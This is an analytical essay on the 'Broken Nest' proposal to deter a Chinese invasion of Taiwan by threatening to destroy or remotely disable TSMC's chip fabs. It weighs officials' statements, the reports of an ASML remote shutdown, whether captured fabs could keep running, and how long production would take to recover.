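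A country can deter an attack by denial, which means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing the attacker that even a successful attack will do it more harm than good. McKinney and Harris base their plan on the view that denial is becoming less effective, because China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China's forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed person's account, and armies often set goals they can't meet, but the plan depends only on Beijing thinking it might win.

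Waiting also has a downside for Beijing, which McKinney and Harris call the cost of restraint. This downside is growing as fewer people in Taiwan identify with the mainland and peaceful unification looks less likely.

The main punishment would be destroying TSMC's fabs. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, and Samsung was the only other source of the most advanced ones. Losing TSMC would cripple China's high-tech industries during a war and hurt its economy for years afterwards. McKinney and Harris expect the Communist Party to fear this because its legitimacy depends partly on economic growth.

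The United States and Taiwan would plan the destruction together, and Taiwan would carry it out. Taiwan's leaders would announce in advance that they would never let China capture the chip industry, and an automatic mechanism might start the destruction as soon as Taiwan confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and prepare to evacuate them, so that China would not get the people who run the machines.

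McKinney and Harris don't expect any single punishment to be enough, so they propose other measures alongside destroying the fabs. Taiwan would buy weapons suited to defence, such as sea mines and truck-mounted missiles, and prepare for civil disobedience and guerrilla war. It would also publish plans to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai. The United States would organise a ban on chip exports to China and might signal that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. In return for peace, Washington would promise not to support Taiwanese independence, which would make waiting easier for Beijing.

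McKinney and Harris argue that Beijing would find a threat to destroy the fabs more believable than an American promise to fight a great-power war, because wrecking some factories would do Taiwan far less harm than such a war. An automatic mechanism would also leave Taiwan's leaders less room to change their minds. Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened in the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that Germany's arms industry relied on. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it the ore for most of the war, so Germany had much less to gain from seizing the mines.

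The parts of the package fit together in a simple calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100, expects a war to cost 90, and puts the cost of restraint at 5. Invading is worth 10 and waiting is worth −5, so invading comes out ahead by 15. If the loss of TSMC would cost China another 20, the threat works only when

20 × (the chance, in Beijing's eyes, that Taiwan goes through with it) > 15

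which means that Beijing has to put the chance above 75 percent. If American promises reduced the cost of restraint to zero, invading would be ahead by only 10, and any chance above 50 percent would do. Most of the dispute over "Broken Nest" is about the size of one or another of these numbers.

### Destroying, bombing and disabling

Public debate has merged three proposals: that Taiwan destroy its own fabs, as McKinney and Harris suggest in their 2021 paper; that the United States destroy them, with or without Taiwan's consent; and that somebody disable the machines remotely without wrecking them. The difference matters a great deal in Taiwan. Writing in the magazine New Bloom, Hioe (2025) notes that an American bombing would be an act of war. Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* nevertheless described the 2021 paper as advising the United States to threaten the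 fabs.

That article was about Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser. On 10 November 2022 O'Brien said that if China took the factories intact it would have a monopoly stronger than OPEC's over oil, and added that he didn't think "we would ever allow" this. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) reported on 13 March that he had gone further in an interview, saying the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". He compared destroying them to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which killed more than 1,000 sailors of a recent ally.

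Asked whether the plants would be gone, O'Brien answered that he couldn't imagine they would be intact, but he did not say that any plan to destroy them existed. On 24 March, at the end of a visit to Taiwan, he distanced himself from the reported remarks, according to FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023). He said that the industry would not survive a war with China, partly because its people would refuse to live under Chinese rule. Taiwanese officials blamed Semafor for twisting his words, according to a Liberty Times article cited by Lin, a contributor to the volunteer fact-checking site Cofacts. That criticism is only partly fair, because although Semafor's headline was firmer than anything O'Brien said, he chose the comparison with the French fleet himself.

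Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, has a better case that he was misquoted. At a Milken Institute conference on 2 May 2023, according to The Washington Times (2023), he called it "one of the interesting ideas out there" to tell China that "if you invade Taiwan, we are going to blow up TSMC". He added that the Taiwanese really didn't like the idea. Taiwan News left out the opening words and quoted him as saying that the United States should make the threat. In a fuller Chinese transcript by Lopi, another Cofacts contributor, Moulton explains that he raised the idea as an example, not because it was the best strategy. On 11 May he told Focus Taiwan that the Chinese Communist Party had edited the video (*Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'*, 2023).

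Elbridge Colby, who now holds office, has taken the clearest position. In May 2023, as a private analyst, he wrote that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". When others said that the choice belonged to Taiwan, he replied that it was "not just a Taiwanese decision". In February 2024 he called "disabling or destroying TSMC" table stakes, or the minimum to expect, if China was taking over the island. Most accounts of his views omit the option of disabling the fabs. According to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*, he also argued that if Taiwan seemed unwilling to destroy TSMC, China would see weak resolve and be more likely to invade.

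Trump then chose Colby as undersecretary of defense for policy. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, Colby said that Taiwan's fall would be a disaster for American interests and pressed the island to raise defence spending towards 10 percent of GDP, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Colby doesn't seem to have retracted the posts about TSMC.

### How Taipei and Beijing responded

Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea each time it came up. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said it was unnecessary because China would get no golden eggs even if it captured the "golden hen". On 8 May 2023 Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said the armed forces' job was to protect Taiwan's people and resources, and that they would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities. In January 2025, after Colby's nomination, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said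 Taiwan would never agree to blow up TSMC. According to MrOrz on Cofacts, Lin also distinguished what Colby had said as a private citizen from what he would do in government.

After Moulton's remarks, a lawmaker from the opposition Kuomintang asked why anyone would destroy TSMC and compared the company to a man punished for owning a precious jade. FTV News reported that a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Progressive Party instead said a propaganda campaign on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, was to blame. Hioe (2023) found that media close to the Kuomintang used the remarks to argue that Taiwan couldn't rely on the United States.

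Beijing has encouraged that argument. Its Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal of "Broken Nest" in December 2021. In March 2023 Foreign Minister Qin Gang accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and in January 2025 a Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman responded to Colby by saying that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). Cruder versions circulated online, including a September 2022 video in which a computer voice said that Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, had confirmed a decision to destroy TSMC. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳影片「摧毀台積電!美國真的宣布了!美國財政部長葉倫親口確認」?* (2022) found that Yellen had said no such thing and traced the story to "Broken Nest", which gave two scholars' own opinions.

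Beijing's anger is weak evidence that the threat worries it. Any talk of Americans bombing Taiwan helps Beijing divide Taipei from Washington, so Beijing would probably have reacted the same way to a threat it thought was empty.

### Do chips matter enough to Beijing?

David Sacks, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser of the same name), argued in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (May 2023) that Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. Sacks also argued that a government that had decided to invade would already have accepted enormous economic losses, so the ruin of Taiwan's chip industry would not deter it.

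McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that this explains why China wants Taiwan but not why it has waited 75 years. It has held off because an invasion would have done China more harm than good. Chips now make invading look better if Beijing expects to capture working fabs, and worse if it expects to lose its supply. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC, and the columnist Chen Feng, who described Taiwan's chip industry as a springboard for China's economy.

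The reply is logically sound, but there is little evidence for it. The two commentators show that some people in China see TSMC as a prize, but not that China's leaders do. McKinney partly concedes this by calling the effect on deterrence marginal and hard to measure. If Beijing valued Taiwan at 200 in the example above, invasion would come out ahead by 115, and a threat worth 20 could not stop it. The threat matters only if Beijing is close to undecided, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

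### Who would bear the cost?

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who sat on the same panel as Moulton, called the destruction of TSMC "a terrible idea". She said it would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year and bring manufacturing to a standstill.

McKinney answers that an invasion would do most of that damage anyway. Other officials also expect a war to be ruinous with or without a plan to destroy the fabs. Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy, said in September 2026 that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). So only the additional harm from destroying the fabs should count against the threat. If the war alone stopped nine tenths of TSMC's production in the first year, and losing all of it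 cost $2 trillion, wrecking the fabs would add roughly $200 billion that year. The gap would widen later, because someone might be able to restart an intact fab but not a wrecked one.

Flournoy's objection assumes, as McKinney points out, that if China conquered Taiwan, the rest of the world would buy advanced chips from the occupied island. McKinney treats this as an absurd thing to plan for. It doesn't seem so unlikely, though, since European countries kept buying Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine, and advanced chips are harder to replace than gas. But if governments would be tempted to keep the fabs running, Beijing has good reason to doubt that anyone would destroy them.

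The hardest problem for "Broken Nest" is that Taiwan might not carry out the threat. Once an invasion had started, the threat would have failed to deter it, and destroying the fabs would deprive Taiwan of its most valuable industry without restoring peace. Taiwan's leaders might reasonably hesitate, especially if they still hoped to win or negotiate. The automatic mechanism is meant to remove that hesitation, but somebody would have to define the trigger. A blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island might not count as an invasion, while a false alarm could destroy TSMC in peacetime. Other critics have objected that destroying the fabs would lock in the worst outcome. McKinney replies that this is intended, because a threat that Taiwan could undo would deter less. That is right about deterrence, but it also means that a mistake would be permanent.

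### Would the threat weaken Taiwan?

Sacks warned that talk of destroying the fabs could weaken Taiwan's will to fight. Taiwanese voters who hear that their main partner would rather wreck their economy than see China take it may decide that resistance isn't worth much and vote for politicians who would accept Beijing's terms.

McKinney blames this reaction on disinformation, which almost always left out that the destruction would follow a Chinese invasion and that Taiwan's own leaders would order it. This is a good answer for the 2021 plan, but not for Colby, who said openly that the decision wasn't Taiwan's alone. Taiwanese voters can find that alarming without Chinese propaganda. Colby's other argument, that an unwilling Taiwan looks weak, also creates a problem for him. If the Taiwanese refuse to make the threat and the United States makes it for them, Beijing learns that the two disagree.

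Another criticism, from The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, is that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips to build missiles, so Taiwan would disarm itself by wrecking TSMC. This probably matters little in a short war, because chips started on the day of an invasion would be finished too late to help, and missiles mostly use older chips that an army can stockpile. It would matter more in a war that lasted a year or more, if the fabs still had power and materials.

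The National Interest also raises a more basic objection, that "Broken Nest" threatens Taiwan's own property rather than the enemy's, and Beijing might be happy to see it destroyed. McKinney has since explained that this was deliberate. One inspiration was Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which Earth holds off alien invaders by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of a hostile universe. A threat of shared ruin can work if the other side would lose enough. For China, that depends on how much it still relies on Taiwan's chips and whether it could buy them elsewhere. The National Interest names Samsung as the alternative, but Samsung has far too little capacity to replace TSMC, and South Korea might join the sanctions.

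The same critics prefer an embargo on chips and chipmaking equipment to destruction. Sacks agrees, arguing that captured fabs would stop working without American and allied equipment and support. McKinney fears that this reasoning invites China to try to capture them, because Chinese engineers might eventually get the machines running well enough. The next section examines whether they could. Deterrence depends on whether Beijing thinks they could, and a government with a long record of copying foreign technology may be more optimistic than its opponents.

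### Export controls reduce the threat

The United States has spent years restricting China's access to advanced chips, and McKinney argues that this undermines the threat to cut them off. If China bought half of its advanced chips from Taiwan, it would lose half its supply when the fabs were destroyed. If export controls had already reduced that share to a tenth, it would lose only a tenth, and its own chipmakers would have had years of practice making chips. In the earlier calculation, halving the loss from 20 to 10 would leave it smaller than an advantage of 15, even if the threat were certain to be carried out.

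If China's chipmakers instead fail to catch up, capturing TSMC would look like China's only way to compete in computing, which would make the fabs a greater prize. McKinney concludes that export controls make it more important to threaten the fabs. An equally reasonable conclusion is that the controls have weakened the threat and made Taiwan's position more dangerous. Sweden's case supports this second conclusion, since Sweden kept selling ore to the country it was threatening.

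Export controls may still be justified, because they also slow China's military and its AI developers, and a government might accept weaker deterrence over Taiwan in exchange. McKinney complains that supporters of the controls don't seem to have noticed this trade-off.

### Evidence that chokepoints prevent wars

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) defend a version of the silicon shield that doesn't require destroying the fabs. They argue that large volumes of trade do little to prevent war when an invader can capture the goods. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War, and Russia targeted Ukrainian gas, farmland and neon. A chip factory is different because it depends on machines, software and chemicals from several other countries. If TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, China would have a strong reason to invade and take over production.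 As things are, conquest would cut the fabs off from their foreign suppliers. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

Their evidence comes from a companion study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, which compares international crises using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks across cases for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. Pham and Scholten report that trade still deters armed conflict, but that the effect depends on what countries trade and whether the goods come from chokepoints, not on the total volume of trade.

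This is useful evidence that the mechanism exists, but it can't settle the case of Taiwan. A study of crises leaves out the disputes that never became crises, where deterrence may have worked best. Countries that share complicated supply chains also tend to be rich and to have allies in common, and either could explain why they avoid war. Russia relied on foreign chips and machine tools that it couldn't make itself, yet it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Perhaps Moscow expected a quick victory and mild sanctions, and Beijing could make the same miscalculation.

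Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. Leaders who expect to lose access may go to war first. Copeland's theory applies to both McKinney's warning about export controls and the chokepoint argument, since every new restriction gives China another reason to think that waiting won't help.

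If Pham and Scholten are right, threatening to destroy the fabs adds little deterrence, because capturing them would already be nearly worthless to China. The threat would matter mainly if Chinese leaders thought they could run the fabs without foreign suppliers.

The original shield has also lost some support in the United States. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's plants can't justify an American war with a nuclear-armed China. TSMC is investing about a quarter of a trillion dollars in American factories, which in theory makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but Goldstein worries that the investment could look like a large bribe to keep Washington committed to the island's defence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* draws almost the opposite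 lesson from American dependence and recommends that Washington use that dependence to argue for stability, both at home and with Beijing.

Goldstein is arguing about what the United States should do, so Beijing still has to guess what it will do. But if more Americans come to agree, Addison's shield gets weaker and Taiwan has to rely more on threats it can carry out alone. The factories in Arizona give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan's fabs, but they also make an American threat to destroy them more credible, because Americans would lose less if the fabs were destroyed.

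### Has any government adopted the idea?

No government is publicly known to have adopted a plan to destroy Taiwan's fabs. Taipei has repeatedly rejected the idea, and Washington has never announced such a plan. The Pentagon's latest National Defense Strategy, which Colby helped write, doesn't mention Taiwan, and Senator Roger Wicker complained about the omission at a hearing (Roque, *Pentagon policy head faces Senate questions over NDS*).

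McKinney believes that Taiwan and the Netherlands have adopted a modified version of the "Broken Nest" proposal. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan, and Taiwan's technology minister hinted soon afterwards that this was possible. This is evidence that the fabs could be disabled, but "Broken Nest" called for a public promise to disable them if China invades, and neither government has made one.

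Military planners may have secret plans to destroy the fabs, and O'Brien's confidence made Semafor's interviewer wonder whether one existed. A secret plan could keep working fabs out of Chinese hands after an invasion, but it could not deter the invasion because Beijing would not know about it.

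## Could the fabs be disabled without being destroyed, and would captured fabs run?

Almost everything publicly known about remote shutdown comes from a Bloomberg story of 21 May 2024, which TechCentral republished. Two anonymous sources said that US officials had privately asked the Dutch and Taiwanese governments what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others, also anonymous, said that ASML had met Dutch officials about the threat and assured them it could disable its EUV machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to judge the risks.

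ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House's National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments didn't reply. Bloomberg therefore reported only what ASML told officials, and nobody has reported a test on a working machine. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has "exercised" using the switch, but Bloomberg mentioned only simulations of an invasion, which may not have involved any machines.

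Two days later a lawmaker asked Wu Cheng-wen, Taiwan's new technology minister, about the story. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024), Wu said that "it can be done" and that the same was true of any machinery linked to the internet. This general remark doesn't confirm any arrangement with ASML. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) suggested that a kill switch might be in the millions of lines of code that control ASML's machines, but this was a guess.

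Better evidence came from a separate dispute in 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had ever made, including 26 out of service, and that it monitored them online, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* This online connection makes remote shutdown more plausible, though ASML might be able to monitor a machine without being able to stop it.

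The Dutch government probably won't settle the matter. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies. The questions were about Lutnick's claim, but the same policy would cover a shutdown. ASML can probably disable its EUV machines in some form, but nobody outside a small circle knows how completely or for how long.

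### Is a shutdown better than destruction?

McKinney considers remote shutdown in some ways cleaner than the destruction "Broken Nest" proposed. A command could stop every machine almost at once, while people wrecking equipment would have to work at several sites, possibly under attack.

McKinney also expects a shutdown to avoid accidental triggering. It isn't obvious why a shutdown would make false alarms less likely, but it would reduce the damage from one. If a false alarm stopped TSMC's EUV machines for two weeks, the world would lose about 4 percent of a year's leading-edge production, plus some spoiled wafers. If it led Taiwan to destroy the machines, the loss would last for years. But a remote connection gives an intruder, human or AI, something to attack in peacetime.

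A reversible shutdown is easier to order, because Taiwan could restart the fabs if the invasion failed. By McKinney's own reasoning, it is also a weaker threat, because a Chinese government that captured the machines intact could hope to revive them. A shutdown would keep the fabs' output from China for a time, but China would still have the technology and could take the machines apart to study them.

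A remote shutdown would also bring ASML and the Dutch government into the decision, which McKinney thinks makes the threat more credible. McKinney has a point, since Dutch ministers would not be under fire or giving up their own country's main industry. But they would have other things to lose. The Economist reports that ASML's DUV-related exports to China accounted for about a third of its revenue in 2025. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked the company's exports, which severely disrupted carmakers in Europe and Japan.

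The Dutch also object to Washington dictating what ASML does. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that the cabinet opposed the MATCH Act, the proposed US ban on servicing, because it would impose American rules on companies abroad. Governments might set such disputes aside in a war, but a shutdown would have to happen within hours or days, and consultation between governments can be slow. Taiwan may be able to avoid this delay. Bloomberg's sources said that both ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines, and TSMC already has access to their systems because it does some of the routine maintenance.

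A command from the Netherlands also has to reach Taiwan. McKinney points out that only fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before invading. Chinese vessels have already cut both cables to the Taiwanese island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. Satellites could carry the command instead, but McKinney judged in late 2024 that the OneWeb service Taiwan was acquiring was inadequate. Unlike Starlink's satellites, OneWeb's can't pass data to one another, which makes the service easier to jam.

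Whoever controls the shutdown therefore has to choose between sending the command while the cables still work, in a crisis that may never become an invasion, and waiting for certainty, when the command may not arrive. Machines that stopped whenever they lost contact with ASML would avoid this problem, but then an earthquake that broke the cables could shut down the world's supply of AI chips. Nobody has reported that ASML's machines work this way.

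### Would a captured fab stop anyway?

Withholding parts and engineers does not depend on a working cable, and several people besides Sacks argue that it would be enough to stop captured fabs from running. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sacks cites Chris Miller's book *Chip War* on three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit thin films on wafers and detect tiny defects. Without them, he argued, China could not even maintain the equipment it had captured.

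Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg presented this as a hint about a shutdown. But Liu explained in the interview that a fab depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. In 2022, Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, gave a similar reason for rejecting the idea of destroying the fabs. In McKinney's summary, Chen's view was that China couldn't use the machines without new parts from ASML.

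Liu and Chen both had good reason to tell Beijing that the fabs would be worthless to it. ASML also had an interest in the argument it made when it denied Lutnick's claim. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's argument that an EUV machine needs such constant servicing that nobody could easily run one without ASML knowing. Still, what is known about the machines mostly supports what Liu, Chen and ASML said.

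*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes about 10,000 ASML support engineers who work inside customers' fabs around the clock in twelve-hour shifts. An engineer trains for nearly a year before working on a machine alone. One engineer noticed by touch a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose, which would have stopped the machine at once if it had burst. An occupier would need people with such experience, unless AI systems could replace them.

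Some of those people would already be on the island. One of ASML's training centres is in Taiwan, and TSMC's own technicians know the routine jobs. Unless they were evacuated, China might force them to come to work, but it is much harder to force them to notice faults such as a warped hose.

Materials might run out before spare parts do, especially Japan's EUV photoresist, which spoils in storage. Gilli and colleagues add that Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the machines that apply and develop the photoresist. Hoya and AGC are among the two or three makers of blank EUV masks, and Lasertec has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect masks under EUV light. All four companies are Japanese, so Japan could probably stop EUV production in an occupied Taiwan even if the Netherlands and the United States did nothing.

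A fab stops when it runs out of any one essential input. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a captured fab has enough photoresist for three months and enough spare parts for twelve. At full speed it stops after three months. At a quarter of full speed the photoresist would last a year, if it didn't spoil first. An occupier that wanted a few chips for its own military could therefore run the fab longer than one that hoped to take over TSMC's business.

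Gilli and colleagues write mainly about copying an EUV machine, which is harder than running a captured one. A would-be copier has to develop a machine, resist, masks and chemicals that all work together, while a captured fab already has them. The occupier has to replace each input as it runs out, but can test the replacement on a process that used to work. This is a real advantage, although approving even one new resist normally takes months with the supplier's help.

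Electricity would be a serious problem during the war but probably not for long afterwards. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned in 2026 that a disruption to its energy supply could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern. The ministry was defending Taiwan as a supplier, and an invasion would be a much harsher test. Fighting or a blockade could cut the power, and even a short cut can ruin partly processed wafers. But if China held the island, it could lift its own blockade and bring in fuel, while it would still have no equivalent source of EUV parts.

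### How have Chinese fabs kept foreign machines running?

In reply to the claim that the fabs would soon stop, McKinney argues that Chinese engineers would, with time, "likely get to a good enough solution", citing their work with DUV machines as evidence. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without any EUV machines, as the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) recounts. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that adapts DUV machines for this kind of work, and Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to build their own tools for it.

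SMIC's success shows that Chinese engineers can get more out of a foreign machine than its maker's government wanted, but it is poor evidence that they could run a fab without any foreign support. The American Enterprise Institute also reports that China's DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does the work on site. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the Dutch government still allows servicing that American rules would forbid. Even the American restrictions are incomplete, as *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) finds that both American and allied companies continue to service equipment in China.

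Industry observers disagree about what would happen if the support ended. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) argues that chipmaking tools degrade rapidly without service, so a servicing ban would matter more than a ban on new sales. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in lithography, fears that a servicing ban would help China. By this account, about 350 immersion DUV machines worth over $25 billion are running there. If ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker would be free to service them, copy their parts and collect machine data that even the fabs can't see now.

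These predictions are compatible if they describe different periods. The machines could deteriorate in the first year or two, while Chinese technicians learned on them, and then partly recover. The MATCH Act would test this. It was still pending in October, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and @lithos_graphein reports that it was attached to the Senate's defence bill by late November.

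Russia is a closer match for an occupier under sanctions. In *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga*, the Dutch ministers Klever and Veldkamp (2024) answered questions about reports that Russian factories were making chips for weapons on old ASML machines, kept running with imported spare parts. The reports suggest that sanctions don't always stop a fab. But old machines are simpler and many companies have used them, so second-hand parts are available. EUV parts would be much harder to smuggle, because ASML claims to know where every machine is and its own engineers handle the parts it ships.

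An occupier could instead strip some captured machines to repair others. TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other company. If even a third of the 340 were in Taiwan, China would have over a hundred. Suppose 5 percent of the machines still running fail each month. With no repairs, 54 out of 100 would be working after one year and 29 after two. If parts from dead machines fixed half of the failures, 74 would be working after one year and 54 after two. Stripping machines for parts works for random faults but doesn't help much with parts that wear out in every machine, such as the mirrors that tin gradually spoils.

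### What would an occupier get?

A captured fab's output in the first months would depend heavily on whether anyone shut down the machines and how much damage the fighting did. If the fabs somehow survived with power, staff and working machines, the occupier could find roughly half a million unfinished 3-nanometre wafers, since TSMC's target is 165,000 a month and each spends about three months in the fab. Finishing a tenth of them would yield as many wafers as SMIC's 7-nanometre lines can make in two and a half months, and with a far better process. But the fighting and power cuts would probably ruin most of them, and any AI processors among them would still need high-bandwidth memory from abroad.

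If a remote shutdown worked, China would get almost none of this. But Bloomberg's sources described a shutdown only for EUV machines, and TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, introduced in 2018, didn't use EUV. An occupier could capture DUV machines of the same general type that Chinese fabs already run, along with the records and perhaps some of the staff needed to make 7-nanometre chips with them. It would lack American and Japanese support for the other equipment. Older-generation production still seems the most realistic gain within a year or two, and it could add usefully to SMIC's capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres.

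Leading-edge production is much less likely over the same period, but it shouldn't be ruled out, because China could gain from an output that TSMC would consider disastrously low. Running the 3-nanometre lines at a tenth of their target would give 16,500 wafers a month, not far below SMIC's whole 7-nanometre capacity. Sustaining even that rate would require EUV resist and replacement mirrors that China can't yet make, so output would probably be lower and fall over time.

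After several years, captured fabs would depend on whether China can make its own replacements. Official plans called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China launched a home-grown advanced machine only in July 2026, according to Sterling's Reuters report *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. China's EUV prototype had made no working chips by late 2025, The Economist reports, and large-scale use looks unlikely before the late 2030s.

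Captured machines would probably shorten that wait. Chinese engineers would have dozens of complete examples to study, and possibly people who had run them. Gilli and colleagues accept that access to a machine could speed up work on its parts, but doubt that it would teach anyone how to make the whole system work reliably. It seems plausible that captured machines would save a few years, but an occupier would still wait until well into the 2030s for dependable leading-edge production. A remote shutdown would do little to prevent this learning, because engineers could still take the machines apart.

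## How long would production take to recover, and what would the loss cost?

Nobody has lost a leading-edge fab outright, so any estimate of recovery time has to come from smaller accidents, how long companies take to build fabs, and how fast toolmakers can equip them. Together these suggest recovery would take four to six years if Taiwan's engineers and the foreign toolmakers survive. If ASML were lost too, EUV production would probably take more than a decade to return to its former volume.

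### Recovery after accidents

Chipmakers usually recover from accidents within days or weeks. The loss figures below are the companies' own, except the 1999 figure, which is a rough total for Taiwan's chip industry.

| Event | Partial output | Full output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | about a week | two to four weeks | several hundred million dollars |
| Power cut at the Yokkaichi memory plant, Japan, June 2019 | within weeks | about a month | 6 exabytes of memory (Western Digital's share) |
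| Fire at Renesas's Naka plant, Japan, March 2021 | four weeks | fourteen weeks | about ¥24 billion in sales |
| Contaminated materials at two Japanese memory plants, early 2022 | some lines kept running | about a month | at least 6.5 exabytes (Western Digital's share) |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | ten hours | three days | about NT$3 billion after insurance |

The 1999 earthquake harmed the fabs mainly by cutting their electricity. After the 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours, and its loss was less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue. TSMC had strengthened its buildings between the two earthquakes, but the 2024 earthquake also struck off the east coast, far from the main fabs, so comparing the two slightly overstates how much the strengthening helped.

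The Yokkaichi power cut lasted 13 minutes and caused the loss of about a month of normal production. After a sudden stop, engineers have to check every machine and work out which half-finished wafers are still good.

The fire at Renesas, which makes chips for cars, is the closest case on the list to the destruction of a fab. It ruined 23 machines on one floor. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent people to help, and at the peak well over a thousand worked on the site each day, but full output still took fourteen weeks to return. The plant also used an older process, so replacement machines were easier to find than EUV machines would be.

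All five recovery times are lower bounds for deliberate destruction, because in every case the buildings stood, the staff came back to work and suppliers could deliver. A large fab has well over a thousand machines, and nobody knows how long it would take to replace them all during or just after a war. The accidents are better evidence about a remote shutdown that someone reverses within days, where the loss might be a few weeks of output.

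### Building fabs again

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in April that building a fab takes two to three years and bringing it to full production takes another one to two (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That makes three to five years in total. In July he gave a longer figure of five to seven years, which includes developing a new process (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A company replacing a fab for a process it already knows could skip that step.

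Fabs have taken longer to build in the United States than in East Asia. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured the time from the start of construction to production for fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average was 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the United States. American fabs of the 2010s averaged 918 days. These averages include many small, simple fabs, so they probably understate how long a giga-fab would take.

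TSMC's record fits this pattern. It began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its first Japanese fab, at Kumamoto, makes much older generations of chips and took about 32 months, with crews working around the clock. The building for the second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but volume production won't begin until the second half of 2027, more than a year later.

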